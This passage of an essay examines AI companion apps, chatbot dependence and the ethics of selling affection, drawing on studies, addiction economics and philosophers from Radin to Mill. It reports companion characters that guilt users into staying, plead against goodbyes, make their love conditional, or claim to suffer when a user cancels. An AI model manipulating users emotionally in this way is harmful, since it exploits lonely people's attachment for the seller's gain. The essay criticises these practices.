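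Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described constant preoccupation, 32% described the chatbot interfering with other parts of life, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down. The last two symptoms together make up dependence, and this study is the most direct evidence so far that some users have them. Companion users reported trouble managing their emotions about twice as often as roleplayers (36% against 17%).

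The study cannot show how common any of this is, because the researchers looked for people who called themselves addicted. Those people were not diagnosed, and some psychologists doubt that chatbot addiction is a real disorder because there is so little evidence of it seriously impairing people's lives. A few hundred anonymous posts cannot resolve that doubt, but they do show that the complaint exists and takes different forms.

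The types seem to need different treatment. Shen and colleagues tentatively suggest that substitution, which means replacing the chatbot with another activity, may work better for roleplay than for the other types. This makes sense, because a person who wants stories can write them or join a tabletop game, while someone who misses a particular character has no obvious replacement. Their evidence is what people said had helped them, and those who recovered may have stopped posting.

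Some product designs make quitting harder. Shen and colleagues quote a Character.AI screen from 2025 warning users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

### What someone can buy to stop

The market in remedies for chatbot dependence is small, and much of the help is free. Reddit has forums for people trying to quit, including one where former Character.AI users count their days without it. Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous, a fellowship modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous, also covers AI. Peer support, including in anonymous groups, has helped people with substance addictions, but there appears to be no trial of it for chatbot dependence. Reddit is also an awkward place for such a forum, because it is itself a feed that earns money from attention.

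Some private clinics that treat gaming and internet addiction now advertise help with dependence on chatbots. Apps sold only for this problem are hard to find, and none seems to have been tested in a published controlled trial. People are more likely to buy a general app blocker. One sec, made by the German developer Frederik Riedel, is an example with some evidence behind it. When a user opens an app she has chosen to restrict, one sec makes her pause for a breath and then choose whether to continue. The basic version is free, and a subscription covers more apps.

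A 2023 study by Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen followed 280 of the app's users for six weeks. People gave up on opening a restricted app in 36% of attempts, and by the end they were trying to open it 37% less often than at the start. These effects are useful for such a simple tool, but that part of the study had no comparison group, Riedel sells the app, and its users were mostly restricting social media. Nobody knows whether a pause for breath works as well when the user is trying to reach a character they love. A blocker also restricts all use of ChatGPT, which the same person may need for work soon afterwards.

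Riedel's app has the weak version of the critics' problem, since a subscriber who loses all interest in her phone no longer needs the app. It does not have the recursive version, because Riedel did not make the apps she is trying to avoid. A chatbot sold as a coach for people dependent on chatbots would be a stranger remedy, and probably a bad one for those who cannot stop asking an AI questions.

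### Purdue's plan to treat opioid addiction

Purdue Pharma is a much starker case of a firm that considered selling a remedy for harm it had helped cause. It made OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and in 2020 it pleaded guilty to federal felonies connected with its opioid business. A complaint by the Massachusetts attorney general, made public in full in 2019, describes Project Tango, an internal plan from 2014 for Purdue to start selling Suboxone, a medicine for opioid addiction.

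According to the complaint, the planners wrote that pain treatment and addiction are "naturally linked" and saw people who had become addicted as an attractive market. They noted that 40–60% of patients would relapse after a first course and need the medicine again. Purdue dropped the plan. Its owners, the Sackler family, have denied wrongdoing and disputed how the state presented the documents.

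Suboxone works and saves lives, so Project Tango can't be faulted for selling a useless remedy, the usual charge against companies that profit from illness. But Purdue would have been paid once for the drug that helped make someone addicted and again for the drug that treated him. Every failure to prevent addiction would have brought in customers, and a relapse would have brought in more revenue. A company in that position has reason to be slow about making the first drug safer, whatever its staff feel about the patients.

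Nothing public shows Meta or OpenAI planning like this. Zuckerberg may believe that his feeds had nothing to do with anyone's loneliness, and OpenAI retired the model people were most attached to. Opioids have also done far greater harm, killing hundreds of thousands of Americans. The comparison holds only for the incentive, and most closely for Meta, whose advertising business can gain from the time people spend both on the feed and with an AI friend.

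A firm can help repair the harm it caused, and some repairs require it, since only OpenAI can retrain ChatGPT and only Meta can change Instagram. The important questions are whether the firm profits from the repair and whether anyone else can check it. In November 2025, a judge approved a bankruptcy plan that turns Purdue into a company that must supply addiction and overdose medicines without making a profit. The New Mexico judge fixed in advance what Meta will pay for treatment, so Meta gains nothing if a teenager needs another year of it.

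OpenAI could have applied the same principle to GPT-4o by keeping the model available free of charge for six months to everyone who already used it, closing it to new users, and offering help to anyone who found losing it hard. This would have used some computing power without bringing in any revenue.

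## Whether attachment is something that may be sold

The objections to companion apps discussed so far concern harm. A subscriber may end up lonelier, be unable to stop, or lose his companion overnight. Some critics also think that affection, or a convincing show of it, should not be sold even if no subscriber is harmed. Their objection might apply to a widower who pays $20 a month for a character that comforts him, and who is attached to it but neither dependent on it nor harmed by it.

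Philosophers use the term commodification for turning something into a good that people price and sell, and that sellers shape according to what sells. They developed their arguments about what may be sold decades before companion apps existed, mostly by considering sex, surrogate pregnancy and kidneys, and they worried mainly about the person selling. With a companion app, the seller is a company, the character presumably feels nothing, and the feelings at stake are the customer's.

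### Goods that become part of a person

In *Market-Inalienability* (1987), the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin gives one of the best-known arguments for keeping some things off the market. She distinguishes fungible property from personal property. An owner loses nothing by swapping fungible property, such as money, for something of equal price. Personal property, such as a home, has become bound up with who its owner is, so taking it away harms her even if she gets its full value in return.

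By this definition, a Replika character is personal to a user who is attached to it but fungible to Luka, which has millions of such accounts. When Luka removed romantic features from Replika in 2023, a refund would not have given users back the partners they had lost.

Radin also counts love, friendship and sexuality among the things that make up a self. She argues that treating them as detachable items with a price means adopting an inferior picture of human life, and that even talking about them in market terms does some damage. Her argument is a reason not to sell affection in instalments. Paradot's "relationship points", for example, encourage the way of thinking she fears. The argument applies less clearly to a plain monthly fee, because the widower is paying for access to the thing he has feelings about, not putting a price on his own feelings.

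Radin does not think every attachment deserves protection. People can be involved "too much, or in the wrong way, or with the wrong things", and she offers no formula for telling when. Someone would have to decide whether loving a chatbot is good for a person before protecting that attachment. The economist Kenneth Arrow doubted that the law should make such decisions. In *Invaluable Goods*, his review of Radin's later book, he argued that the state is not clearly better than people in a market at judging which goods are deeply personal. He added that the effect of market language on behaviour is unclear.

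Radin considers a domino theory, on which selling something to some people gradually spoils the unpaid version for everyone. If this is true of affection, the paid and unpaid kinds cannot simply exist side by side. She does not assume that this happens, and notes that people love homes that also have a market value. Muldoon and Parke suggest how it could happen with companions, though this is so far a conjecture. A man used to a female character who always accommodates him may come to expect the same of women.

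Radin's practical proposals are milder than her theory. She would decriminalise prostitution, because a ban hurts poor women whose other options may be worse, but would forbid pimping, recruitment and probably advertising. She calls this incomplete commodification. Isolated people who buy AI companionship are in a similar position, since a ban would take away the substitute without supplying a friend. The same reasoning would probably support allowing companion subscriptions but restricting how companies promote them and what they charge extra for.

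### Friendship under market rules

In *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (Anderson, 1990), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asks how economic goods differ from other goods. Her answer, which she developed in *Value in Ethics and Economics*, starts from the idea that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. We use a hammer, respect a stranger and love a friend. She argues that markets suit things we value for their use. A Pomona College course handout, *Anderson's criticism of markets*, lists five norms that she thinks govern market goods. The table compares each norm with what people commonly expect of a friend.

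| Market norm | In a purchase | Between friends |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | Neither side owes anything beyond the deal | Each cares who the other is |
| Egoistic | Each side looks after its own interests | Each sometimes puts the other first |
| Exclusive | The buyer alone enjoys what she paid for | They enjoy the friendship together |
| Want-regarding | The seller supplies what the buyer wants | A friend may refuse, for her sake |
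| Exit | An unhappy customer leaves | An unhappy friend says what is wrong |

A companion subscription combines the norms of a sale with those of friendship in a way that favours the seller. The company may change the product, raise the price or close, as any seller may. But the customer gets a reproachful message when he tries to log off, and feels that he owes an explanation, as he might to a friend but not to a shop. Anderson's criticism is stronger against this imbalance than against the price.

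She argues for limiting markets to protect freedom, by which she means having many ways to express how we value things. Some sales can close off the alternatives. Nobody has to start paying for friends because Nomi exists, so her argument would count against the subscription only if it made unpaid friendship harder to find or keep. Her argument therefore depends on the same evidence about displacement as the complaint about harm.

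Even if selling something is a bad way to value it, the sale may not warrant prohibition. The philosopher Debra Satz, in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, gives the examples of buying a wedding toast and giving cash as a present. Both may be tasteless, but "in a liberal society, we give people the right to be crude."

### Many apps, but one supplier of the character

Satz (2010) argues in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* that certain markets are troubling because of how buyers and sellers stand towards each other, rather than because of the meaning of what they trade. In her view, a market can become "noxious" if it has one or more of four problems: people who do not understand the deal or have no say in it, people in a very weak bargaining position, extreme harm to individuals, and extreme harm to society.

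The first is a serious problem for companion apps. Satz observes that a woman who has never been pregnant cannot really know how hard it will be to hand over the baby, and that such ignorance is most likely when a deal takes a long time to complete. A new subscriber likewise cannot foresee how attached he will be in a year or what the company will have done to the character by then. Satz is also troubled by products aimed at young children, even when nobody suffers serious harm.

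Companion apps can give a company more bargaining power as a user becomes attached. Satz is concerned with desperately needed goods that have few suppliers, and a lonely man choosing his first app has hundreds of options at modest prices. A year later, however, only one company can supply the character that remembers his wife's illness. That company now has a monopoly and could charge him according to how much he would grieve if he lost the character. A rival's lower price would not help him.

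She counts a market as harming individuals only if it leaves them destitute or below a minimum of wellbeing or control over their own lives. The suicides alleged in the lawsuits against Character.AI would meet this threshold, but the small average effects in the trials would not. In her account, markets can also harm society by making people servile or dependent, so that they have to beg for what they need. Replika's users had to plead with a company for their partners, but too few people use companion apps regularly for this to threaten equal citizenship yet.

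For an attached user, then, the subscription does badly on Satz's criteria of understanding and bargaining power, and sometimes on harm. Satz thinks the response to a noxious market should fit its defect, with better information where people don't understand the deal and more alternatives where they have too few. She does not infer that such a market should be illegal. Love also has no special status in her account. A predatory loan would be objectionable on the same grounds, and she accepts that credit markets may turn out worse than markets in sex.

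### What people may do for free

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski deny that any such market is wrong in itself. In *If You May Do It for Free* (2015), they argue that whatever a person may do for free, she may also do for money. Murder for hire is wrong because murder is wrong, with or without payment. They say a critic must find something that is permissible as a gift but not as a sale, and then show that no redesign of the market would remove the objection. In *If you can do it for free* (Brennan and Jaworski, 2021), they require the redesign to be realistic. They also accept regulation to prevent exploitation, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Markets without Limits*.

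Companion apps give their thesis a good deal of support. A character that begged people not to log off would be just as manipulative if volunteers gave it away. Nearly all of Character.AI's users paid nothing, and that did not protect them. Most complaints about these apps therefore fail the first part of the test, because they concern what the product does rather than whether someone pays for it.

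Critics who object to payment itself often argue that a sale expresses the wrong attitude, whatever its effects. *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (Brennan and Jaworski, 2015) calls this a semiotic objection and distinguishes three versions. Applied to AI companions, these are that buying affection treats it as a mere tool, that the purchase signals disrespect for friendship, and that money introduces distance where there should be closeness.

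Brennan and Jaworski reply that the meaning of money varies from place to place. They report that the Merina of Madagascar consider it disrespectful for a husband not to pay his wife after sex. They argue that if a market does good but our customs make it look degrading, we should change the customs, as people did when they stopped seeing life insurance as a bet on death. They apply this argument to Satz too, but Taylor (2020) argues in *Satz and Semiotics* that she never made a semiotic objection. Satz's rejection of arguments from meaning suggests he is right.

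Their reply works best for kidneys, where they expect a market to save thousands of lives. Companion apps have been shown to relieve loneliness for an evening, so people give up less by rejecting that market out of distaste. But distaste alone is a weak reason to stop the widower.

Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, tries to defend the objection without appealing to custom. He grants that market symbols are contingent and matter less than the benefits of markets, but holds that the objection concerns the stance someone takes rather than symbols. If a man pays a stranger to visit his dying mother because he cannot be bothered to go, he wrongs her in any culture. A company that sees a customer's grief mainly as a reason he will renew his subscription takes a similarly bad stance, whatever money means to either of them.

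Sparks, in *Can't Buy Me Love*, starts from the fact that a purchase expresses a preference. Love and admiration are responses to what someone is like, so payment cannot produce them, and a buyer gets only a substitute. A person who regularly buys the substitute when he could have the real thing shows that he prefers the substitute. Sparks concedes that this does not follow when the real thing is unavailable or costs too much, though never trying to find it may still show something about the buyer.

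His argument fits a husband who ignores his wife to talk to his AI character, but it hardly applies to someone with nobody to talk to. Yet the husband would be treating her no better if the app were free, because he shows his preference by how he spends his evenings, and the $20 he pays adds very little to that.

### Paid carers and paid smiles

People routinely pay nurses, childminders and therapists for care. Well-off women in nineteenth-century Britain hired companions to live with them. Satz points out in her Boston Review essay that a paid carer can still feel attached to the children she looks after. Satz treats friendship as one of the few goods that sale destroys, but a carer need not sell friendship. The family pays for her time and skill. Any affection she feels is not part of the sale, and she may keep visiting long after the job ends.

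A companion app reverses this arrangement. The company sells the displays of affection themselves, and the character cannot add anything of its own beyond what was sold.

In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild studied how companies sell the warmth of human workers. She used "emotional labour" to mean work in which people manage their feelings to produce the manner their employer wants. Her main example was flight attendants trained by their airline to be warm to passengers. Some only put on a smile, which she called surface acting, while others worked themselves into feeling the warmth, which she called deep acting. She feared that workers who did this for a living would lose touch with what they really felt. Carrier's *Gifts and commodities* cites her in noting that commercial relations can be cheerful and gracious while remaining impersonal.

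A chatbot removes the harm that most concerned Hochschild, because nobody has to be charming to a man who insults her. That is a real gain, and it removes much of the traditional case against selling intimacy. But a human worker also set limits, because she got tired, went home, and could refuse. Muldoon and Parke, drawing on the scholars Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora, object that programmed companions offer a fantasy of ease in which whatever provides the care cannot refuse. Carers must also be paid a wage, while an hour of Character.AI's computing cost about a cent, so a company can supply affection to millions of people all night.

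The customer loses a possible ally as well. A home carer who thinks her agency is overcharging an old man can choose to tell him or ring his daughter, though she may lose her job for it. A companion character will give such a warning only if the company's design allows it.

### Bonds that only one side feels

People who say that a paid-for bond is not real may mean that the character does not love the user. That is very likely true, but payment is not the reason, since it is just as likely to be true of a free chatbot. They may instead mean that the user's own attachment is fake. The grief of Replika's users is strong evidence that such attachment is real, though one-sided.

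One-sided bonds are common, and many are good. Readers grow fond of characters in novels, and widows talk to their dead husbands. Pets are an intermediate case because they respond, and Sparks repeats Brennan and Jaworski's observation that people buy animals and then love them. Such bonds can comfort people, help them think, or keep a memory alive, but they cannot provide the experience of being chosen by someone who could have chosen otherwise. A person who has that experience elsewhere loses little by also being fond of a chatbot, but its absence is serious for someone who has nothing else.

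A critic may answer that readers aren't misled, while a companion tells its users that it loves them. The philosopher Michael Sandel makes a similar point in Boston Review about bought wedding toasts. If a toast moves the guests only because they don't know a professional wrote it, he argues, that is a reason to think it a corrupt version of the real thing. But most companion users know they are talking to software. Muldoon and Parke explain users' reactions with the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief", an automatic response that conflicts with what a person believes, like flinching at a shark in a film.

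Film audiences react to things they know are unreal, and their reaction is not a sign that they have been cheated. Likewise, an actor who says "I love you" on stage deceives nobody. An AI character that claims to suffer when a user cancels a subscription is different, because the claim affects a real decision about money.

Selling a one-sided bond has a long history too. When Arthur Conan Doyle killed off Sherlock Holmes in 1893, angry readers cancelled their subscriptions to the magazine that printed the stories, and he eventually brought Holmes back. Replika's removal and partial restoration of romance look much like this, except that Replika changed the companions its users already had. Holmes's readers lost only future stories, and the publisher could not alter the ones they owned.

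### Whether the fault lies in the sale or in the control

Suppose a man pays $300 once for an AI companion that runs on his own computer, and its maker cannot read his chats, alter the character or charge him again. Another man gets his companion free, but the maker keeps it on its own servers, chooses advertisements based on what he confides, and tests which replies keep him talking. Hardly anyone would think the first product worse, as it would be if selling attachment were the main wrong. The first product is also technically possible, since several developers publish language models that people can run at home.

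The first product still raises worries, because its owner has a partner who cannot refuse him, and he may neglect other people for it. But these worries would apply equally if a friend had given it to him, so Brennan and Jaworski are right that the price is not what makes it wrong.

The critics have a stronger case against the current business, where the same company controls the character and profits from the user's difficulty in leaving. Either alone is easier to accept. A charity that ran a companion service would have great power over its users but would earn nothing by keeping them. A novelist profits from her readers' devotion but cannot rewrite the copies they own. A company with both the control and the profit can adjust the character a person loves according to what makes him pay.

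Landlords also control and profit from something personal to someone else, yet few people think renting out homes is wrong. Many countries instead restrict the reasons for eviction and require landlords to give notice, which Luka did not give its users. These rules exist because a home matters to a tenant in ways that the rent does not measure.

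## How far free choice answers the objection

Many subscribers would answer the critics that they know what a companion app is and want it anyway. The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of such choices in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people, and that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Mill also calls for people to do much more to promote one another's good, but through advice and argument that leave the decision to the person whose life it is.

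Mill's case rests partly on the idea that a voluntary choice is evidence that the chooser finds the thing desirable, or at least endurable. In his example, if a man is about to cross a bridge that others know to be unsafe, and they have no time to warn him, they may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, nobody but the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, so others may warn him but not hold him back. Judging by the trials so far, a companion app is more like the risky bridge.

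OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, takes a similar view of ChatGPT. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), he writes that the company describes this view internally as "Treat our adult users like adults". He says an adult who asks the model for flirtatious talk should get it, and that OpenAI should extend freedom as far as it can without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom.

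Users make the same case for themselves. Replika's subscribers demanded their AI partners back, and ChatGPT's users protested when they lost GPT-4o. They know things a questionnaire may miss, such as how bad their evenings were before they had the chatbot. Some professionals agree that the comfort is real, including the therapist quoted in the title of TechRadar's *'Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful'* (2026).

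Overruling lonely people's choices is also insulting. A woman whose illness keeps her at home, and whose friends have mostly stopped visiting, might find that an hour with her AI companion makes the evening bearable. A critic who has never met her would be telling her that she is mistaken about her own good. Few people would say this to a healthy man who spends every evening watching football. Disabled people have long had to listen to others explain what is good for them, and a policy that protects lonely people from their own choices risks adding to that.

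### OpenAI's retreat from adult content

OpenAI's attempt to apply the principle went badly. In October 2025, Altman said that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to adults. When critics including the businessman Mark Cuban objected, he replied that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its approach to age limits on R-rated films, according to Fortune (2025). Futurism reports that he made an exception for users in a mental health crisis, whom OpenAI would treat very differently from other users. The exception is sensible, but it covers some of the people most likely to become dependent.

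The company planned to launch this "adult mode" in December 2025, delayed it twice, and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, gives several reasons. Advisers warned that explicit chats could foster unhealthy emotional attachments. The software that estimates users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time. Models trained on sexual material also described illegal acts, which engineers struggled to filter out. Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a small gain.

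When OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's Adult Mode, a spokesperson still defended the principle of treating adults like adults but said that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. The feature had no launch date in September 2026, as Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports.

This is all consistent with Altman's principle, since a company may decline to sell something that adults are entitled to buy. But OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachments. If it needs that research to learn what attachment does to its users, it can hardly assume that they already know.

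### Choosing while lonely

An unmet need for attachment may affect people's choice to use a companion app. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reviews research in which people turn to AI companions when that need goes unmet, and some keep using them despite anxiety and guilt. If the app keeps a subscriber lonely, she renews each time because of that loneliness, and the company can't cite her renewals as proof that the app serves her well.

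The best reply is that people in need can still judge for themselves, as they do when they choose food while hungry or plan a funeral while grieving. If distress made consent invalid, a depressed person could not agree to treatment. Mill allowed others to step in only when someone is a child, delirious, or in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents reflection. Ordinary loneliness does not prevent reflection, although a quarrel with a beloved character at two in the morning might. The claim that apps keep their subscribers lonely is also the least tested step in the critics' argument.

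The appeal to free choice is a good enough answer to anyone who wants to forbid the purchase. It is less convincing when someone renews for the third year, because a choice is weaker evidence of what is good for a person once the product has helped form the wish. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, the researchers assigned the topics, and participants who discussed emotional matters came to rely on the chatbot more than those who discussed policy. Reliance included wanting to talk problems over with it between sessions. The gap grew from about 7 points out of 100 in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

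### Preferences that fit poor options

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which people form without noticing in order to stop wanting what they cannot have. He illustrated them with Aesop's fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One of her examples is Jayamma, an Indian labourer who did not protest when a brick kiln paid women less than men for heavier work, because she thought this was how things were.

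A man who has had no friends for ten years may similarly decide that people are more trouble than they are worth and prefer his character on Nomi. Critics would say that he prefers it because he had so few options, and that his preference doesn't show what is good for him.

But outsiders can use this argument to dismiss almost anyone. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected to people dismissing disabled people's testimony that their lives go well as sour-grapes adaptation. The man on Nomi may have tried clubs and dating for years and reached a considered view. Many companion users have not adapted in Elster's sense at all, because they still want human company. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a participant told her chatbot that she felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because she seemed to have nobody else.

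Even where a preference is adaptive, taking away the app removes one of the man's poor options without improving the others. Nussbaum's own remedy is to give people real opportunities, including for friendship, and leave adults free to decline them. For the housebound woman, that might mean transport and a visitor. If she had both and still preferred the chatbot, it would be much harder to dismiss her preference as sour grapes.

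### Wanting without approving

Some users already disagree with their own choices, so no critic needs to overrule them. Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes ordinary desires from desires about desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving. When he gives in, he acts on a desire he does not endorse. A willing addict has the same craving and is content with it.

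Two Replika subscribers who both log in every night could differ in the same way. This is more likely if people can keep wanting something after they stop liking it, as seemed to happen to some participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. When a user deletes the app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Wednesday, she has made two conflicting choices, and the principle "respect her choice" doesn't settle which one to follow.

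But the disapproving desire is not always the wiser one. A man may wish he did not want an AI girlfriend only because his brother would laugh at him. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson asked why a desire should have special authority just because it is about another desire. What the person does when calm is a better sign. Someone who sets up a blocker on a quiet afternoon, or asks a friend to hold the password, is probably acting on more than embarrassment.

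### The rational addict

Economists have argued for decades about whether people like this need help. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, hold that even strong addictions usually follow from a consistent plan. In their model, a person's wellbeing depends on how much she uses a product now and on a stock of past use. Leaving out some refinements, the stock changes as follows:

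change in stock = current use − (rate of fading × stock)

With a harmful product, a larger stock of past use lowers her wellbeing, so the same amount of use satisfies her less, but it also raises the value of using a little more. She foresees both effects, and each time she uses the product only if the pleasure outweighs the money and the future harm. Becker and Murphy call a product potentially addictive for someone if using more today leads her to use more later. Their examples include cocaine, religion and other people, so a chatbot would fit easily.

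In the model, a bereavement or a divorce might lead to years of use because it makes the product more valuable for a time. The user's stock of past use builds up, and by the time the grief eases, it is large enough to keep the user going. Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy but say they would be "even more unhappy" if somebody stopped them. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't, and argue that both will act when they find a way to make the long-term gain exceed the short-term loss.

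If this is right, governments should restrict an addictive product only for the sake of other people, as with any other product. But the model assumes that a new user can foresee how attached she will become, which she usually cannot.

### Always quitting next month

Gruber and Kőszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, agree that addicts look ahead. Using birth records, which note whether mothers smoke, they found that smoking fell after US states passed cigarette tax rises but before the rises took effect. But people who look ahead may still fail to follow their plans. In a survey Gruber and Kőszegi cite, 56% of high school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% had quit by then.

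Their model allows for this by giving everything after the present a lower weight. Ignoring ordinary discounting, which matters little over a few months, the value of a plan today is

this month's wellbeing + β × (total wellbeing in later months)

where β is a number between 0 and 1. At β = 1 the user is as patient as Becker and Murphy's rational addict.

Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving an AI companion lowers a subscriber's wellbeing by 30 points in the first month because she misses the character. In each later month, her wellbeing is 10 points higher than if she had stayed, because she sleeps more and sees her sister. She considers the next 12 months when deciding whether to leave.

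| Plan | This month | Next 11 months | Value if β = 0.7 | Value if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit now | −30 | +110 | 47 | 80 |
| Quit next month | 0 | +70 | 49 | 70 |
| Quit in two months | 0 | +60 | 42 | 60 |
| Never quit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A patient user quits now, but a user with β at 0.7 puts it off because quitting next month looks slightly better. When next month arrives, she faces the same payoffs and puts it off again. After a year she is 80 points worse off than if she had quit at the start, though she never decided to stay for good.

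The subscriber doesn't foresee that she will keep postponing. If she did, she would delay by a month at most, because waiting two months is worth less to her than quitting now. The result also depends on β. *On the Feasibility of Market Solutions to Self-Control Problems* (Kőszegi, 2005) cites estimates of β from 0.6 to 0.9 for periods of a week or a month, and at 0.9 this subscriber would quit at once.

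Gruber and Kőszegi conclude that governments should consider the harm people do to their later selves, which they call an "internality". They value the life lost per packet of cigarettes at about $30, and calculate that even mild impatience justifies at least a dollar of extra tax. In the example, a charge worth a little over 2 points a month would make the subscriber quit now.

A tax on companion apps would be much harder to justify. Nobody can say how much an hour with a character harms a user's health, and the contented widower would pay the tax too. Mill thought that taxing drink solely to make it harder to get differed only in degree from banning it. In a reply published by the Cato Institute, a writer agrees with his future self about smoking but insists that he should side with that self by choice, not because of a tax.

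That objection is much weaker against a limit that the user sets herself. Kőszegi doubts that companies will reliably sell such limits, since a rival can profit by helping the customer break them. A companion app is partly protected from this, because no rival has the character she talks to. But the company can break its own limit by selling a plan that stops the chat after 30 minutes and then offering another hour for a dollar. Kőszegi shows that if customers are even slightly too optimistic about their willpower, such a contract can give them no self-control at all.

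All this assumes that companion users resemble the smokers in Gruber and Kőszegi's model, and even real smokers may not fit that model. The two economists admit that they have not proved that smokers' preferences shift in this way, because their data could not separate their theory from Becker and Murphy's. No one appears to have run the equivalent study on companion subscribers. A simple first step would be to ask subscribers each month whether they intend to still be subscribed in three months, and then check whether they are.

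### The seller at the moment of leaving

In this model, a small change in the pain of leaving can determine whether the subscriber quits. If that pain were 23 points instead of 30, she would quit now. At 24, she would keep postponing. To keep her subscribed, a company would only need a character that makes each goodbye a little sadder, as several apps' characters already do.

Participants in Chen and Hiniker's interviews said that such pleas worked, and some characters made their love conditional on how much the user put into the relationship. Someone who stays for these reasons is still choosing, but the seller has changed her options.

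Defenders of free choice can reply that all sellers persuade. A gym offers a discount to members who try to cancel, and friends beg each other to stay for one more drink. Adults cope with this, and many users of AI companions do leave.

This is true, but it is a poor reason to protect the practice, and Mill would have accepted it only with conditions. He could not decide whether the law should let someone keep a gambling house, because the owner profits from other people's weakness. He opposed prohibiting alcohol, since most customers drink harmlessly, but called the sellers' interest in excess "a real evil" that justifies restrictions on them. He also denied that anyone can be "free not to be free", and thought that people should generally be able to withdraw from personal commitments.

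So anyone who defends companion apps because users freely choose them should want the apps to be easy to leave. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companions, gives a reasonable standard. Users should be able to delete memories or leave without guilt, and the character should not express jealousy, neediness or distress when they go. An adult who enjoys a jealous character in a story could still ask for one, as long as the jealousy stops when she says she is logging off.

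### Telling users what they already know

Disclosure respects choice more than any other measure. Mill approved of warning labels on poisons because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the bottle is dangerous. By the same reasoning, several governments require chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human.

But most companion users know this. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes people who are aware that a chatbot is programmed and still attribute intentions to it. One person Chen and Hiniker interviewed suspected that the platform was nudging her to chat, but still came to feel that her companion's sense of time depended almost entirely on their conversations. She would have learned nothing new from a reminder, and her feeling did not come from a false belief that a reminder could correct. The writer of a post on the Oxford Uehiro ethics blog likewise suspects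 that warnings may not overcome people's tendency to see minds in such systems.

Reminders could even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a 2026 opinion paper by the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that a reminder could deepen the distress of someone who is already isolated. Campos-Castillo, quoted in The Independent, says that people are more willing to confide in chatbots because they believe a non-human will not judge or tease them. Reminding those users that a chatbot is not human draws attention to the quality that attracted them to it.

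This is an argument rather than a trial result, and some evidence points the other way. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which people revealed more, and felt more supported, when they thought the chatbot was a person. Labelling a chatbot as AI therefore matters to users who are unsure what it is or whom the seller has misled, but it matters less to those who already know it is artificial because they chose features such as its hair colour.

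Telling a user that the character is not human also leaves open whether it can suffer, which she needs to know when it begs her to stay. A company could tell her things she may not already know, such as how many people who meant to use the app for a month were still paying after two years, whether the company had instructed the character to object to goodbyes, and how many hours she spent on the app last month. A subscriber who is always about to quit would learn more from the number of times she has said so than from any statement that the character is software.

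### People who never chose the app

Mill's principle protects choices that affect only the chooser, but a person's choices about her friendships also affect her friends. Suppose eight people meet for a weekly quiz that needs at least five players. If four of them come to prefer an evening with an AI companion, the other four lose their quiz even though they didn't choose to use one. In the French trial, the people who talked to AI every day ate more dinners alone, and some of those dinners probably left somebody else without company too.

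Wide use might also change what people say to each other. College students in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) told chatbots about conflicting thoughts they would not have felt safe sharing with their partners. Their partners may hear fewer careless remarks as a result, or may miss complaints they could have done something about. In *Don't Talk to People Like They're Chatbots* (2024), Cahn and Schneier warn that the habit of talking to machines could make human conversation blander or ruder.

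Mill has a strong answer to part of this objection. Whoever wins a job in a crowded profession does so at the expense of the other applicants, but society gives them no right to compensation unless the winner used force or fraud. Similarly, nobody has a right to her friends' company at a Thursday quiz, and people have always stopped going for other reasons, such as having children or buying a television.

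The harm to others is also still mostly a prediction, since few adults use companion apps often. If it happened, it would be a good reason to spend public money on places where people meet, but it would not justify making anyone go to them.

### Using, staying and accepting the terms

"She chose it" can refer to three different choices, and consent covers some better than others. One is the choice to use a companion app at all. Consent fully covers this choice for adults who know the app is software, including the housebound woman and the man who wants an AI girlfriend, unless they are in an acute crisis or the company has lied about the product.

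Her choice to stay is less secure. It deserves the same respect if leaving is about as easy as joining was and if she would endorse the habit when she thought about it calmly. An automatic renewal shows neither. The company therefore can't treat two years of monthly payments as 24 acts of consent, but a critic can't assume they were failures of will either.

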